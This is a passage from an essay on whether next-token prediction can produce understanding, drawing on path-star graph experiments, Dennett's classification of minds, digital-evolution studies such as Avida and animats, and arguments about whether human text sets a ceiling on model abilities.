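The last two predictions need only a single lookup, and networks learn this quickly. Bachmann and Nagarajan call the shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once the network has learned the shortcut, the later tokens contribute almost nothing to the loss, so they no longer train it to trace the path. Only the first choice still provides that training, and getting it right takes several lookups in a row, some of which don't lower the loss on their own. If a path needs five operations and the network has ten candidates for each, there are 10⁵ = 100,000 combinations,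 of which only one gives the right answer reliably. On new graphs like the one above, the network therefore picks 3 or 9 at random, follows the arrows without a mistake and arrives at the wrong end half the time.

The experiments matched this account. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained networks on 200,000 graphs of the same shape with different labels, until the networks fitted the training examples perfectly. On new graphs of that shape, accuracy was about 1/d, no better than guessing among the d arms. This happened with transformers, the design behind most language models, with Mamba, a different design, and with a version of GPT-2 that had already been pretrained. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the networks nearly always followed that arm to its end, even if it led away from the goal. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) reports that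 a network learned the start first, then the goal, then the nodes between them, while its choice of first step stayed at chance on new graphs.

Two changes to the training helped. The networks did far better when they had to write the path backwards from the goal, so they were capable of learning the solution. Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried a form of multi-token prediction, in which they replaced the correct earlier tokens of the answer with uninformative placeholders, so the networks had to work out the whole path from the graph alone. In most cases the networks then couldn't fit even the training examples, but on some of the easier graphs they learned a method that also worked on new ones.

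Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiment is better evidence about the objective than the cipher results, because they kept the networks and graphs the same and changed only how they trained on the answers.

### Replies to the graph experiments

Later experiments reproduce the failure but find it in a narrower range of conditions. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), next-token training stayed at 50% accuracy on stars with two arms, while multi-token training succeeded. On graphs that branch at every step, where the previous node no longer determines the next, next-token training began to work too. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), multi-token prediction failed on the largest stars, and only a network that also learned the order of the upcoming tokens found every path. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact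 World Models* (2025) attributes one disagreement between papers to the supply of training data, since some generate new graphs for every batch while the original task reuses a fixed set of 200,000.

In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) argues that the task shows much less about next-token prediction than Bachmann and Nagarajan thought. Several small changes made it learnable with standard next-token training. One was to name a random node on the correct arm as the goal instead of always naming its end. In the small graph above, a network needs one lookup to find the first step when the goal is 12 and two when it is 5. By solving the easier cases, the network learns part of the method it needs for the harder ones. Training on arms of different lengths helped for the same reason. Since the Clever Hans cheat remained available in both versions,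 Frydenlund concludes that the real problem was the lack of easier steps to learn from. However, none of the changes kept working as the graphs grew, and the largest graphs in the study had only five arms or 15 nodes to an arm.

A later study by Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, had a very different outcome. Its networks memorized a single star of up to 50,000 nodes instead of reading a new graph in each prompt. They learned the individual arrows in both directions and practised the first step on three quarters of the arms. They could then choose the first step towards the end of an arm whose full path they had never seen, in some cases with 100% accuracy. When the researchers put the graph back in the prompt, the original failure returned.

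Inside the successful networks, the numbers that stood for nodes on the same arm had become similar, so the network could compare the goal with each possible first step instead of tracing the whole path. This arrangement appeared even when the networks practised only single arrows, for which a lookup table would have worked just as well. The table was also easier to learn, forming in two training steps on a tiny graph, whereas the map-like arrangement took about 100. Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested several standard explanations for why networks learn a map instead of a table, and none was enough. As with the network that had to answer questions about the subway, a table and a map can both satisfy the same objective, and we can't tell from the objective alone which one a network will learn.

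### From a mark to a limit

People carry marks of their evolution, which supports the view that origins matter. McCoy and colleagues give a human example for each part of the problem a system has to solve. The environment has changed since the taste for sweet and fatty food evolved, so cheeseburgers still appeal to people who would be better off with lettuce. The goal changed when our ancestors began to walk upright on a skeleton that had evolved for four legs, which contributes to lower back pain. The blind spot comes from the body's construction, because the optic nerve leaves the eye through a patch of the retina with no light receptors.

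People can still understand the things these legacies affect. Someone on a diet can want a doughnut and know why eating it is a bad idea, and people discovered the blind spot and can explain it. So the comparison with evolution doesn't support inferring a lack of understanding directly from the marks of prediction. It does give us reason not to expect a language model to make the same mistakes as a person, even if the model understands a good deal.

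The objective may also leave its mark only as extra effort. In *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025), networks learned to find the shortest path through a graph by writing out their working. They learned wasteful working that backtracked more readily than an efficient method that used a table of partial results. Like o1's use of extra tokens on the rarer acronym task, this shows inefficiency rather than inability.

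To show a limit of next-token prediction, a critic would first have to give the models every reasonable chance to succeed. McCoy and colleagues note that to claim models can't do a task, one would have to show that they fail under every way of prompting them. The critic would also have to compare objectives while keeping the network and the data the same, and use networks without post-training, because post-training could hide a limit of prediction or introduce a new problem. Finally, the missing ability would have to be one that understanding requires. An inability to work out the consequences of a change in a described situation would be much more serious than a failure to decode a shuffled sentence, which is poor evidence about understanding.

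The graph experiments compare the objectives well, but they don't give next-token training every reasonable chance. Bachmann and Nagarajan cite theoretical results showing that some multi-step problems become learnable by next-token prediction if the training text includes each step before the answer. Their networks learned only from finished answers and had to find the path without writing out the steps. Text written by people contains both finished answers and worked solutions, so the question for pretraining is how often the steps are missing.

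Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that next-token prediction fails to teach models to plan stories. A novelist may invent a character's past to resolve a conflict, but reveal that past only after the conflict. A model that is always given the correct earlier chapters during training could learn to write a plausible resolution without learning to plan one. They offer this as a conjecture and say it would be hard to test.

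Convincing evidence of a limit would be a kind of problem on which next-token training stays at chance as the networks and data grow, even when the training text includes worked solutions. Another objective would also have to succeed on that problem with the same networks and text. The difficulty with larger graphs that Frydenlund reports may be partial evidence of such a limit, but multi-token training also fails on some of those graphs, so the next-token objective may not be what makes them hard.

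## The case that evolved competence falls short of understanding

The comparison with evolution can also support the view that language models lack understanding. Natural selection has produced many organisms that do clever things without understanding them, so if training resembles evolution, language models may do the same. The linguists van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro take this view, placing language models in the lowest category of the philosopher Daniel Dennett's classification of minds.

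### Competence without comprehension

Beavers hate the sound of running water. When an experimenter played recordings of it through loudspeakers, the beavers plastered the loudspeakers with mud. Dennett (1994), in *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, uses the experiment to argue that beavers and people build dams in profoundly different ways. In a stream, covering whatever makes the noise tends to stop the leak, so a beaver can spend months building a good dam without any idea of what a dam is for.

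Dennett calls this competence without comprehension, and he finds the same idea in computing. "Computers" were once people who had to understand mathematics to do their jobs. In *A Perfect and Beautiful Machine*, Dennett explains that Alan Turing realized a machine could do the same work in mechanical steps, without knowing what arithmetic is. Dennett accepts that comprehension exists, but he told Big Think that it is an effect of many competences, not their source.

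Clatterbuck (2018), in *Dennett's Canon and Major Cognitive Transitions*, quotes Dennett's rule for deciding whether an animal understands what it is doing. If its behavior "can be explained without appeal to comprehension", we shouldn't assume any. Applied to language models, the rule puts the burden of proof on anyone who says the models understand. But Clatterbuck points out that such rules depend on strong assumptions about what kinds of mind exist and how they evolved. Those assumptions come from the study of animals, so it is unclear how far the rule applies to a network trained on human writing.

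### Four kinds of creature

Dennett's classification, the Tower of Generate-and-Test, sorts creatures by how they come up with possible behaviours and weed out the bad ones.

- A Darwinian creature has behaviour that its genes fix in advance, and only its species adapts, over generations. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro give the example of a bacterium that finds its way by chemical traces.
- A Skinnerian creature, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, tries out actions and repeats the ones that bring a reward, like a rat learning its way through a maze.
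- A Popperian creature, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, tests actions in its head first. A person might rehearse an awkward conversation and drop an opening line that would give offence.
- A Gregorian creature, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, uses tools that others have made, above all words. Gregory's example is a pair of scissors, which lets people cut well without having to invent scissors.

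Dennett argues that a Popperian creature's tests are useful only if its brain contains a lot of information about the outside world. The four kinds of creature are meant to be simple, and Dennett (2018) calls them "just cartoons or caricatures of actual kinds of minds" in *Comment to Clatterbuck*.

### Why the lowest rung

In van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro's comparison, a network's random starting weights and the small changes at each training step supply the variation, and prediction error provides the selection. They don't think pretraining is Skinnerian, because the model isn't an agent that acts and gets rewards. They also note that a person would need about 2,855 years of non-stop reading to get through GPT-3's training text, which they consider closer to evolutionary time than to a lifetime. They got this figure from ChatGPT-5, and it matches reading 300 billion words at 200 words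 a minute.

Their confidence varies. In the introduction they state outright that training is a form of evolution, but when they argue for this in detail, they say only that training "may represent" a low-level Darwinian process and is "not necessarily" one of the higher kinds of learning. In the conclusion they drop this caution and call the models Darwinian creatures. They also call them "mirrors that reflect the statistical structure of human thought".

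Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro also conclude that the models lack intentionality, the capacity of mental states to be about things in the world. They argue that animals developed goals because goals helped them survive, whereas a model's only "goal" is to reduce prediction error. Their comparison with evolution counts against this argument, since animals pursue food and safety rather than fitness itself. If training really is evolution, a model could likewise acquire aims other than reducing prediction error. Their other reason, that the models have access to the world only through text, doesn't depend on the ladder.

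### What follows for human language

The paper is mainly about a dispute in linguistics. Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too little language to work out its grammar, so part of the grammar must be innate. For example, Dutch speakers can shorten "dat is goed" ("that is good") to "das goed", but they can't shorten "ik weet wat dat is" ("I know what that is") to "ik weet wat das". Children get this right even though no parent teaches it. Critics such as Steven Piantadosi think language models show Chomsky is wrong, because the models learn a great deal of grammar without any built-in rules.

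Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro reply that the critics have mixed up three processes. Chomsky's followers hold that a child's grammar matures, much as an organ grows when the body gets food. Learning, by contrast, builds grammar from experience. If training a language model is a kind of evolution rather than maturation or learning, its success can't show which of those two happens in children. A transformer's design also favours some patterns over others before any training, and the paper compares this to a genome.

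Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro suspect that models and people have arrived at similar grammars by convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop similar traits. If so, a trained model should pick up an unfamiliar human language from fairly little data but struggle with an invented one that breaks the innate rules. They would also test whether models agree with native speakers about constructions that almost never occur in text. They write that if the models fail, human grammar involves something that even very fast evolution can't get from text alone.

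Their point about children holds even if "learning" is the right word for training. A system that has read for the equivalent of thousands of years shows that grammar can be recovered from an enormous amount of text, but Chomsky's argument is about the small amount of language a child hears. Showing that the models don't understand is harder, because that argument depends on their belonging on the lowest rung.

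### Do language models belong there?

Dennett did not make this placement himself. In Tufts Now's *Daniel Dennett’s Been Thinking About Thinking—and AI* (2023), he said language models were "largely unanticipated, certainly by me" and described the spread of AI software as cultural evolution.

A product of evolution can also be above the lowest rung. In his 1994 lecture, Dennett describes Skinnerian creatures as a subset of Darwinian ones and Gregorian creatures as a smaller subset still, so people are Darwinian creatures too. Even if training is evolution, knowing how a model came about doesn't settle what it can do. To show that a model is merely Darwinian, one would have to show that it can't change its behaviour in response to experience, which is how van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro themselves describe the rung.

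In-context learning is a problem for that claim. A model with fixed weights can read the definitions of a few invented words and use them correctly in its next sentence. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro's own prediction raises the same difficulty, since a model that picked up a new language from little data, as people do, would be learning in a way that a merely Darwinian creature cannot. The main reservation is that a model usually loses what it learned in context when the conversation ends, whereas a rat that has learned a maze still knows it the next day.

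It's unclear which higher rung this kind of learning belongs on. If a user keeps rejecting answers until one works, and the model sticks to it, that resembles Skinnerian trial and error, but learning from examples does not. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, thinks the ladder is missing a kind of creature, which he calls Humean after David Hume. The standard example is Pavlov's dogs, which learned that a bell predicts food without having to try out actions or be rewarded for the right one. Pretraining looks much like this too, since the next token in the text is the same whatever the network predicted.

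Reinforcement learning in post-training fits the Skinnerian description better, because it strengthens whichever of the model's own answers scored well. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro compare human feedback to sexual selection instead, which keeps the whole process Darwinian. Skinner thought that conditioning carries on where inherited behaviour stops, so whether training belongs on the Darwinian or the Skinnerian rung depends partly on whether one thinks of a model in training as a lineage or as an individual.

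Reasoning models seem to go further. They write out an attempt, find a mistake in it and discard it before answering, as a Popperian creature would. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro say it is "not clear" that language models can do this. They consider the models' reasoning far from an internal model of the world, though they also cite a study that suggests otherwise.

What counts as reaching the Popperian rung depends on how strictly one defines it. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems*, a 2025 paper, sums it up as "Popperian predictive models", which taken literally would include any language model. Dennett sometimes asks only that a creature not choose its first action blindly, so he counts fish. Godfrey-Smith objects that Pavlov's dogs would then qualify too. He requires a creature to work out the consequences of an action internally before choosing it, and he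 isn't sure that any animals besides people do so.

Clatterbuck asks what selects among a Popperian animal's options, since the animal hasn't acted yet and needn't understand its own internal model. Dennett answers that in simple cases the animal may go by feeling, because some options have a bad "smell". He adds that people often reject hypotheses this way, without analysing them. DeepSeek-R1 did something similar when it doubted a correctly decoded message because the result wasn't sensible English. It was checking its answer, but it relied on a quick impression that was misleading. A model comes much closer to Godfrey-Smith's standard when it works out what a program will print and rewrites the program because that output would be wrong.

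Many models can now also act and see what happens. In 2023 the philosopher Raphaël Millière said on the Sentience Institute podcast that language models, unlike toddlers, don't test hypotheses and learn from feedback from the world. A coding agent that runs a program, reads the error message and tries a different fix does test hypotheses, even if its weights stay the same.

A language model may not belong on any single rung of the ladder. Godfrey-Smith argues that abilities above the Skinnerian level don't form a single sequence, so an animal can have one advanced ability without another. Suppose an animal sees the wind shake a branch and fruit fall. It could learn to look for fruit on windy days, or realize that it can shake the branch itself. In an experiment with a similar structure, two-year-old children found the new way to get a reward, but New Caledonian crows didn't. Bees, which have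 tiny brains, can apply the rule "choose the larger one" to objects of new sizes. A language model could also be good at some of these things and bad at others, and calling it Darwinian would hide those differences.

### What culture did

Dennett's ladder also casts doubt on the evolution reply's premise that a process selecting only for fitness produced human understanding. Clatterbuck notes that the large differences between humans and chimpanzees arose in only about six million years, and Dennett attributes much of that change to culture. His example is the thought that it's Tuesday, which neither a hippopotamus nor a person who had never come across the days of the week could have. In his account, human brains acquire methods and information from "millions of other brains to which we are not genetically related".

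The psychologist Merlin Donald thinks people can do much more without language than this suggests. He cites Brother John, a monk whose epileptic seizures left him unable to use or understand words, even silently, for minutes or hours at a time. During a seizure he could still judge what was going on around him and carry out complex skills. Dennett replies that Brother John had learned many of those skills through language, and compares his case to barefoot waterskiing, which is possible only for a short time and after the right preparation. That reply is fair for Brother John, but it leaves open what someone never exposed to language could understand. Dennett also accepts that genes contribute, as children seem to have a head start with certain abstract concepts, such as ownership and being alive.

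If Dennett is broadly right, selection produced brains that could absorb a culture, and people gained most of their understanding through years of talk, teaching and correction. A sceptic can then say that a simple objective is not enough by itself, and that humans had much more than that. Defenders of the evolution reply might point to animals with little culture, but Dennett's rule discourages crediting those animals with comprehension. How much this weakens the reply depends on how demanding a notion of understanding one uses. If a crow understands something about its puzzle box, selection and individual learning were enough to produce that understanding. But if only people understand, culture may also be necessary, and a defender has to show that language models have it or can do without it.

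Training text gives a language model much of what human culture has accumulated. The text is, in van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro's phrase, "the collective output of human Gregorian intelligence", so a network no more needs to reinvent the calendar or long division than a child does. Ancestral humans had to build up such tools over many generations. Dennett's view of how comprehension develops also helps defenders of the analogy. Children use words before they understand them and gradually adjust their meanings to match those of the people they talk to, so comprehension is "an effect of linguistic practice, not a prerequisite". If so, a model's use of words it doesn't yet understand doesn't prove that it never will.

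However, learning from a record of linguistic practice is different from taking part in it. During pretraining, nobody answers the network, misunderstands it or asks what it meant. Dennett thinks people gain a great deal from making mistakes in public, where others can correct them. A model gets such correction only after pretraining, from human ratings and its users. Culture can also pass on competence without comprehension. Dennett says culture carries information that no single person has ever understood, and someone can use scissors well without knowing why the blades are shaped as they are.

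## Whether text is a rich enough environment

Bacteria and humans descend from a common ancestor and evolved under the same objective, so the objective can't explain why humans came to understand things and bacteria did not. This is the main way evolution limits the analogy. Anyone who thinks next-token prediction could lead to understanding has to identify what besides the objective would produce it, and the obvious candidate is the text.

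*Naturalism and teleology* (Godfrey-Smith, 2012), a chapter from a book first published in 1996, sets out the environmental complexity thesis, which holds that the job of cognition is to help an organism cope with complicated surroundings. If an animal's food always lies in the same place, the animal can feed without perceiving or remembering much. Once the food moves about, an animal that can find out where it has gone will leave more young. A reviewer in Times Higher Education pointed out that the thesis doesn't depend on any particular theory of how the cognitive machinery works. It could therefore apply to a network as well as to a brain.

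Bacteria live in the same world as people, and often inside them, so an environment's complexity has to be relative to the organism. It depends on how much of the variation around the organism affects its reproduction. Bacteria differ from one another on this measure. Lyon notes in *Environmental complexity, adaptability and bacterial cognition* that microbiologists already treat the number of signalling proteins in a bacterium's genome as a sign of how complex its ecology is, although the number isn't always a reliable guide to the complexity of its behaviour.

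Regularity must matter as well as complexity, because a mind would have nothing to exploit in an environment without regularities. *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, by Turner, Morgan and Griffiths, contrasts the thesis with signal detection theory, which suggests that cognition exploits regularities through biases. For example, an animal that bolts at every rustle relies on the regularity that predators rustle.

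A direct test would keep the objective the same, change the environment and compare the results. Nobody can do this with animals over millions of years, but several groups have done it with computer programs.

### Rewards for simpler skills

*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) describes such a test in Avida, a software world where small programs copy themselves, sometimes with errors, and compete for processing time. Each population began as 3,600 identical copies of a program that could copy itself but do nothing else. Programs earned extra processing time, and so left more copies, by performing any of nine logic functions. The easiest functions doubled the rate at which a program received processing time, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings of 32 ones and zeros and outputs a 1 wherever they match. With shorter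 strings, 1100 and 1010 would give 1001. The shortest program for EQU that the researchers could write had 19 instructions.

They then varied which functions earned a reward.

| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 360 | 124 |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the last row failed even though they tried more variants, about 21.5 million each on average, compared with 12.2 million for the populations that were rewarded for every function. No particular simpler function was necessary, but whenever EQU appeared, the parent of the first program to perform it could already perform at least four of the eight others. In the population that Lenski and his co-authors traced most closely, EQU depended on 35 instructions, and the program also needed 22 of these for simpler functions.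 The last mutation before EQU destroyed a simpler function and cut fitness by more than half, but EQU disappeared when the researchers reversed it.

In all of these environments, fitness meant leaving copies, but only some also rewarded the intermediate skills that led to the hard one. Text seems to reward intermediate skills well. A network lowers its loss a little by learning which words are common, a little more by learning that "squirrels" takes a plural verb, and more again by keeping track of who is speaking. The star-shaped graphs were an exception until Frydenlund added easier cases. A rich environment therefore has to be large and varied and also contain the intermediate steps to hard skills, which a body of text could lack even if it mentioned every subject.

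### Memory in simulated animals

EQU is a fixed operation on two numbers and involves no perception. In *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats* (2014), Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues evolved simulated animals, or "animats", that had to perceive and act. Each animat had two sensors, up to four internal elements and two motors that moved it left or right. Its genes determined how these were connected. Blocks drifted sideways as they fell from above. The animat had to catch blocks of some sizes and avoid others, but each sensor registered only whether part of a block was directly above it. Animats that did better over 128 blocks tended to leave more offspring. The researchers ran selection for 60,000 generations, 50 times for each of four tasks.

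| Task | Sizes to catch | Sizes to avoid | What the animat needs memory for | Average final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | The block's direction | 94% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | Its direction and size | 94% |
| 3 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | Much the same as in task 2 | 83% |
| 4 | 3 and 6 | 4 and 5 | Combining at least three moments | 80% |

Albantakis and her co-authors counted the mechanisms in each network that did something their parts could not do separately, and measured how far the network worked as a single whole. Both measures were lowest in task 1 and highest in task 4. Of the 13 animats that ended with perfect scores in task 1, seven had no feedback between their internal elements. In task 4, all eight animats that scored above 90% had such feedback. Variety made much less difference than memory. Task 3 has twice as many block sizes as task 2, but among animats with similar scores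 it led to only slightly more complex networks.

In the same experiments, animats with fewer or less reliable sensors evolved more complex networks, because they had to rely more on memory. Text also gives a network a very narrow view of the world, which can increase the need for internal processing as long as the network can work out the missing facts from the text. A separate objection is that some sensory information may be impossible to recover from text.

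These measures come from integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness, but the finding about memory doesn't depend on accepting that theory. The networks were tiny, so they indicate which direction a demanding environment pushes evolution, but not how far. *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution* (Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues, 2013) reports a related result from digital organisms whose best decisions depended on past experience. Organisms in one population evolved a way to count their steps, even though counting was only indirectly related to fitness.

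### The same prediction task on different data

Neither experiment involved learning by prediction. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, kept prediction as the objective and varied the complexity of the data. They used elementary cellular automata, which are rows of ones and zeros that change according to a fixed rule. A cell's next value depends only on its present value and those of its two neighbours. Under Rule 90, for instance, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its neighbours is 1. A single 1 then grows into a pattern of nested triangles, which begins like this:

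- 0001000
- 0010100
- 0100010
- 1010101

There are 256 such rules. Some soon produce uniform rows or short cycles, some produce chaos, and a few produce complex structures. The researchers trained a separate network, with a modified version of GPT-2's design, on the output of each rule they selected. They then froze everything except the input and output layers, which they retrained for three new tasks. Two were puzzles about shapes that change colour or position, and the third was predicting the next move in games between strong chess players.

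Networks trained on more complex data learned the puzzles faster and predicted chess moves more accurately, but only up to a point. Several chaotic rules led to poor results on the harder puzzle and on chess, probably because their output was too close to noise. The best data was hard to predict but still had patterns to find, which fits both Godfrey-Smith's thesis and the point about regularities.

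Networks trained on complex data also used earlier rows, even though the current row is enough to calculate the next one. Zhang, Patel and colleagues suspect that this extra processing is what helped with the new tasks, but they did not remove it to test the idea.

The experiment counts against the limiting claim, because it shows that a network can learn something transferable by predicting data that no mind produced. It also confirms that the objective isn't enough on its own, since networks trained on the same objective learned much less from dull data. The paper's conjecture that "creating intelligence may require only exposure to complexity" goes well beyond these results, because predicting a chess move is easier than choosing a good one, and some of the network's performance came from retraining its outer layers.

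*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) continues in this direction, using automata in which a small neural network replaces the fixed rule. It cites Shinnick and colleagues (2025), who found modular structures for algorithmic reasoning in transformers trained on data generated by simple procedures.

### A fixed text and evolving rivals

In all of these experiments the environment stayed as the researchers had set it up, but animals face predators, parasites and competitors that evolve in response to them. Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014), in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, tested the effect of adding parasites to Avida. Their host programs could live by performing any of the nine logic functions, and harder functions brought no extra reward. A parasite could infect a host only if they had at least one function in common,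 and it then took 80% of the host's processing time.

None of the 50 host populations without parasites evolved EQU, but 17 of the 50 with parasites did. A host could escape infection by switching to a function that the parasites lacked. Parasites often kept the ability to attack earlier hosts, so hosts couldn't escape by going back to an old function and had to find new ones, which were usually harder.

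The researchers then removed the parasites' ability to respond to the hosts. In one version, they held the mix of parasites fixed as it was halfway through an earlier run. In another, they replayed the parasite changes from an earlier run, regardless of what the new hosts did. In both versions, the hosts became more complex than hosts without parasites, but less complex than hosts whose parasites evolved with them.

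A body of training text resembles the frozen or replayed parasites. It doesn't become harder as the network improves, and once the network predicts a passage well, it can learn little more from it. The network also can't change the text, whereas organisms partly make their own surroundings, as a beaver does when it dams a stream. *The Extent to which Organisms Construct their Environments* (Bedau, 1996) discusses this point in response to Godfrey-Smith's book. Even the environment in a plain flask can become more complicated. The website of the LTEE, a long-running experiment on *E. coli*, reports that the bacteria discovered "new ways of making a living" in their flasks and that separate lineages came to coexist.

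The comparison with the parasites is inexact, and one difference supports the case that text is rich enough. A host is safe once it has a single function that the frozen parasites lack. A network can't rely on a single skill, because its loss is averaged over the whole body of text, and mastering recipes doesn't improve its predictions of legal arguments.

Defenders of the evolution reply can also point out that people wrote the text while coping with the kind of environment that Zaman and his co-authors found so productive, one full of other people who were adapting to them. A lawyer drafts a letter to anticipate the other side's answer, and a poker player explains in a memoir why a bluff stopped working. To predict such texts well, a network has to learn something about what the writers were responding to. But the network is trained only on a recording of the contest. The results with replayed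 parasites suggest that a network can learn a good deal from a recording, though less than from a live opponent. That experiment used logic functions, so it can only hint at what happens with text.

### Why text might teach so well

According to Nolfi, networks acquire skills indirectly because the prediction error is informative, written language is unusually predictable, and there is an enormous amount of it to train on.

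By "informative" Nolfi means that the error reliably reflects the network's skills, falling when they improve and rising when they get worse. This resembles the Avida environment in which every function earned a reward. Nolfi writes that the error "always" behaves this way, which is too strong, since some of the lookups in the star graphs lowered the loss only in combination. The claim is more plausible for most ordinary text.

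Nolfi's point about predictability depends on a comparison with robots. When a robot pushes an object, a tiny difference in the angle can completely change the result a few seconds later, which limits how well the robot can predict it. Words on a page don't drift in this way. He applies this only to the spoken or written form of language, not to language as a whole. Teacher forcing also keeps the network's own mistakes from accumulating during pretraining. The poor results from chaotic automata support his point, because they too suggest that models learn poorly from unpredictable data. Text about the weather or the stock market is still partly unpredictable, however good the reader.

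Nolfi estimates that children hear between 30 and 110 million words by the age of ten, while GPT-3 trained on more than 200 billion, at least 1,800 times as many. He thinks that so much text may be necessary to make up for the lack of interaction with the world. If so, the amount of text doesn't show that text is a better environment than a child's, because a large amount may make up for a worse environment.

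### Whether human text sets a human ceiling

If a network learns from text because text records what people do, it may learn only what people can do. Nolfi suspects this is true. People shaped language with the abilities they had, so human abilities should be enough to understand anything written in it. A network that learns whatever it needs to understand human text would then not need to develop "alien abilities", his term for abilities unknown to humankind. He contrasts language models with AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself and found strategies people had not known.

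Nolfi's ceiling limits which kinds of ability a network can acquire, not how well it can perform. He thinks a network could outperform any one person because it can combine the knowledge of many people and process thousands of words at once without forgetting any. He cites an experiment in which a single network learned several Atari games by imitating a different expert player on each, and outperformed some of those experts.

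Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting a writer can take more intelligence than being that writer. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. Someone can write the entry "8633, 89, 97" by multiplying two primes, but a network that has just read "8633" has to find the factors to predict what comes next. Similarly, a scientist can report the result of an experiment by looking at the instruments, but a perfect predictor would have to work out the result from the description of the method. Predicting which mistake a person will make also takes more insight than making it.

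Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is "harder than being an actual human". Readers objected that this compares perfect prediction with ordinary human performance. People cleverer than anyone alive would presumably also be better at living a human life. The objection doesn't affect the narrower claim that the loss keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level.

This shows that the objective itself doesn't stop at human ability, but training won't necessarily produce every ability the objective rewards. Yudkowsky accepts that a language model won't learn to factor large numbers through next-token prediction. Nearly correct guesses earn little reward, so the network is in much the same position as the digital organisms that were rewarded only for EQU.

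His examples do expose a gap in Nolfi's argument. Nolfi infers what a network needs to predict a text from what a reader needs to understand it, but a reader can understand a table of experimental results without being able to predict the next entry. When text records what happened in the world rather than what somebody decided to say, a network could reduce its loss by using skills that no person has. Networks might learn some of those skills if the text contains steps that lead to them.

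A chess experiment shows how a predictor can outdo the people it learned from without any new kind of skill. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a transformer on records of games and found that it sometimes played better than every player in its training data. They prove that low-temperature sampling can make this possible. Temperature is a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most probable outputs. At temperature T, the chance of choosing option i is

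pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

where p is the model's original probability and the sum runs over all the options. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of players find the best move in some position, and the rest split evenly among four different mistakes. A model that has learned these proportions plays the best move 60% of the time at T = 1. At T = 0.5 the figure is 0.36 / (0.36 + 4 × 0.01) = 90%, and at T = 0.25 it is over 99%. The players' mistakes differ, so they lose out to the move that most players agree on.

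This raises performance above that of every player, which is consistent with Nolfi's ceiling. It can't correct a mistake that most players share, because a low temperature would make that mistake more common.

### New proofs and the ceiling

Recent results in mathematics look like stronger evidence against a human ceiling. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results found by AI. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, describes several of them, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are very hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for many years. She told him that the AI's version relied on "a completely new bizarre code" and called it "alien craziness". In November, Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*,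 reported that Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis. The proof is 17.4 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

Nolfi used the word "alien" for what prediction would not produce, but these proofs don't test his claim. They came from models that had also been through post-training, and reinforcement learning can reward correct answers that no person has written down. AlphaZero surpassed human play through this kind of trial and error, which Nolfi expressly exempts from the ceiling. A strange construction also need not come from a new kind of ability. Mathematicians invent unfamiliar constructions too, and Moshkovitz thinks there is a lot to learn from this one.

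One reviewer of Yudkowsky's essay wrote that the limits of pure text prediction had become an academic question by 2024, because developers were adding so many other kinds of training. That seems right for forecasting what AI systems will do, but the question still matters to the evolution reply, which is a claim about what prediction can produce. Testing those limits would require a model that had only been pretrained, and a skill that no one who wrote its training text had. A failure would be hard to interpret, since a base model often doesn't attempt the task it is given.

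## How selection over generations differs from gradient descent

Natural selection and gradient descent both build complicated things out of many small changes. They differ in what they change, what information guides each change, and how steady the target is. Critics of the evolution analogy need a difference that affects what the process can produce, not just how quickly it does so.

### One generation and one training step

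Take organisms that reproduce by copying themselves. From one generation to the next, selection changes each variant's share of the population by the rule

pᵢ′ = pᵢ fᵢ / f̄

where pᵢ is the share of variant i now, fᵢ is its average number of offspring, f̄ is the average over the whole population, and pᵢ′ is the variant's share in the next generation. Here is one generation with three variants and invented numbers.

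| Variant | Share now | Offspring | Share × offspring | Next share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.375 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.375 |
| C | 0.1 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.25 |

The fourth column adds up to f̄ = 1.6, and dividing each entry by 1.6 gives the last column. C's share grows by a factor of 2.5. But a variant D that would leave ten offspring can't spread until mutation produces it, because zero times ten is zero. The offspring counts also don't show why C does well. Its genome may differ from A's in a thousand places, and a single number isn't enough to tell which few helped. Sexual reproduction eases this problem by putting each gene into many combinations over the generations.

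Gradient descent applies the following rule to every weight in a network:

wⱼ′ = wⱼ − η × (slope of the loss with respect to wⱼ)

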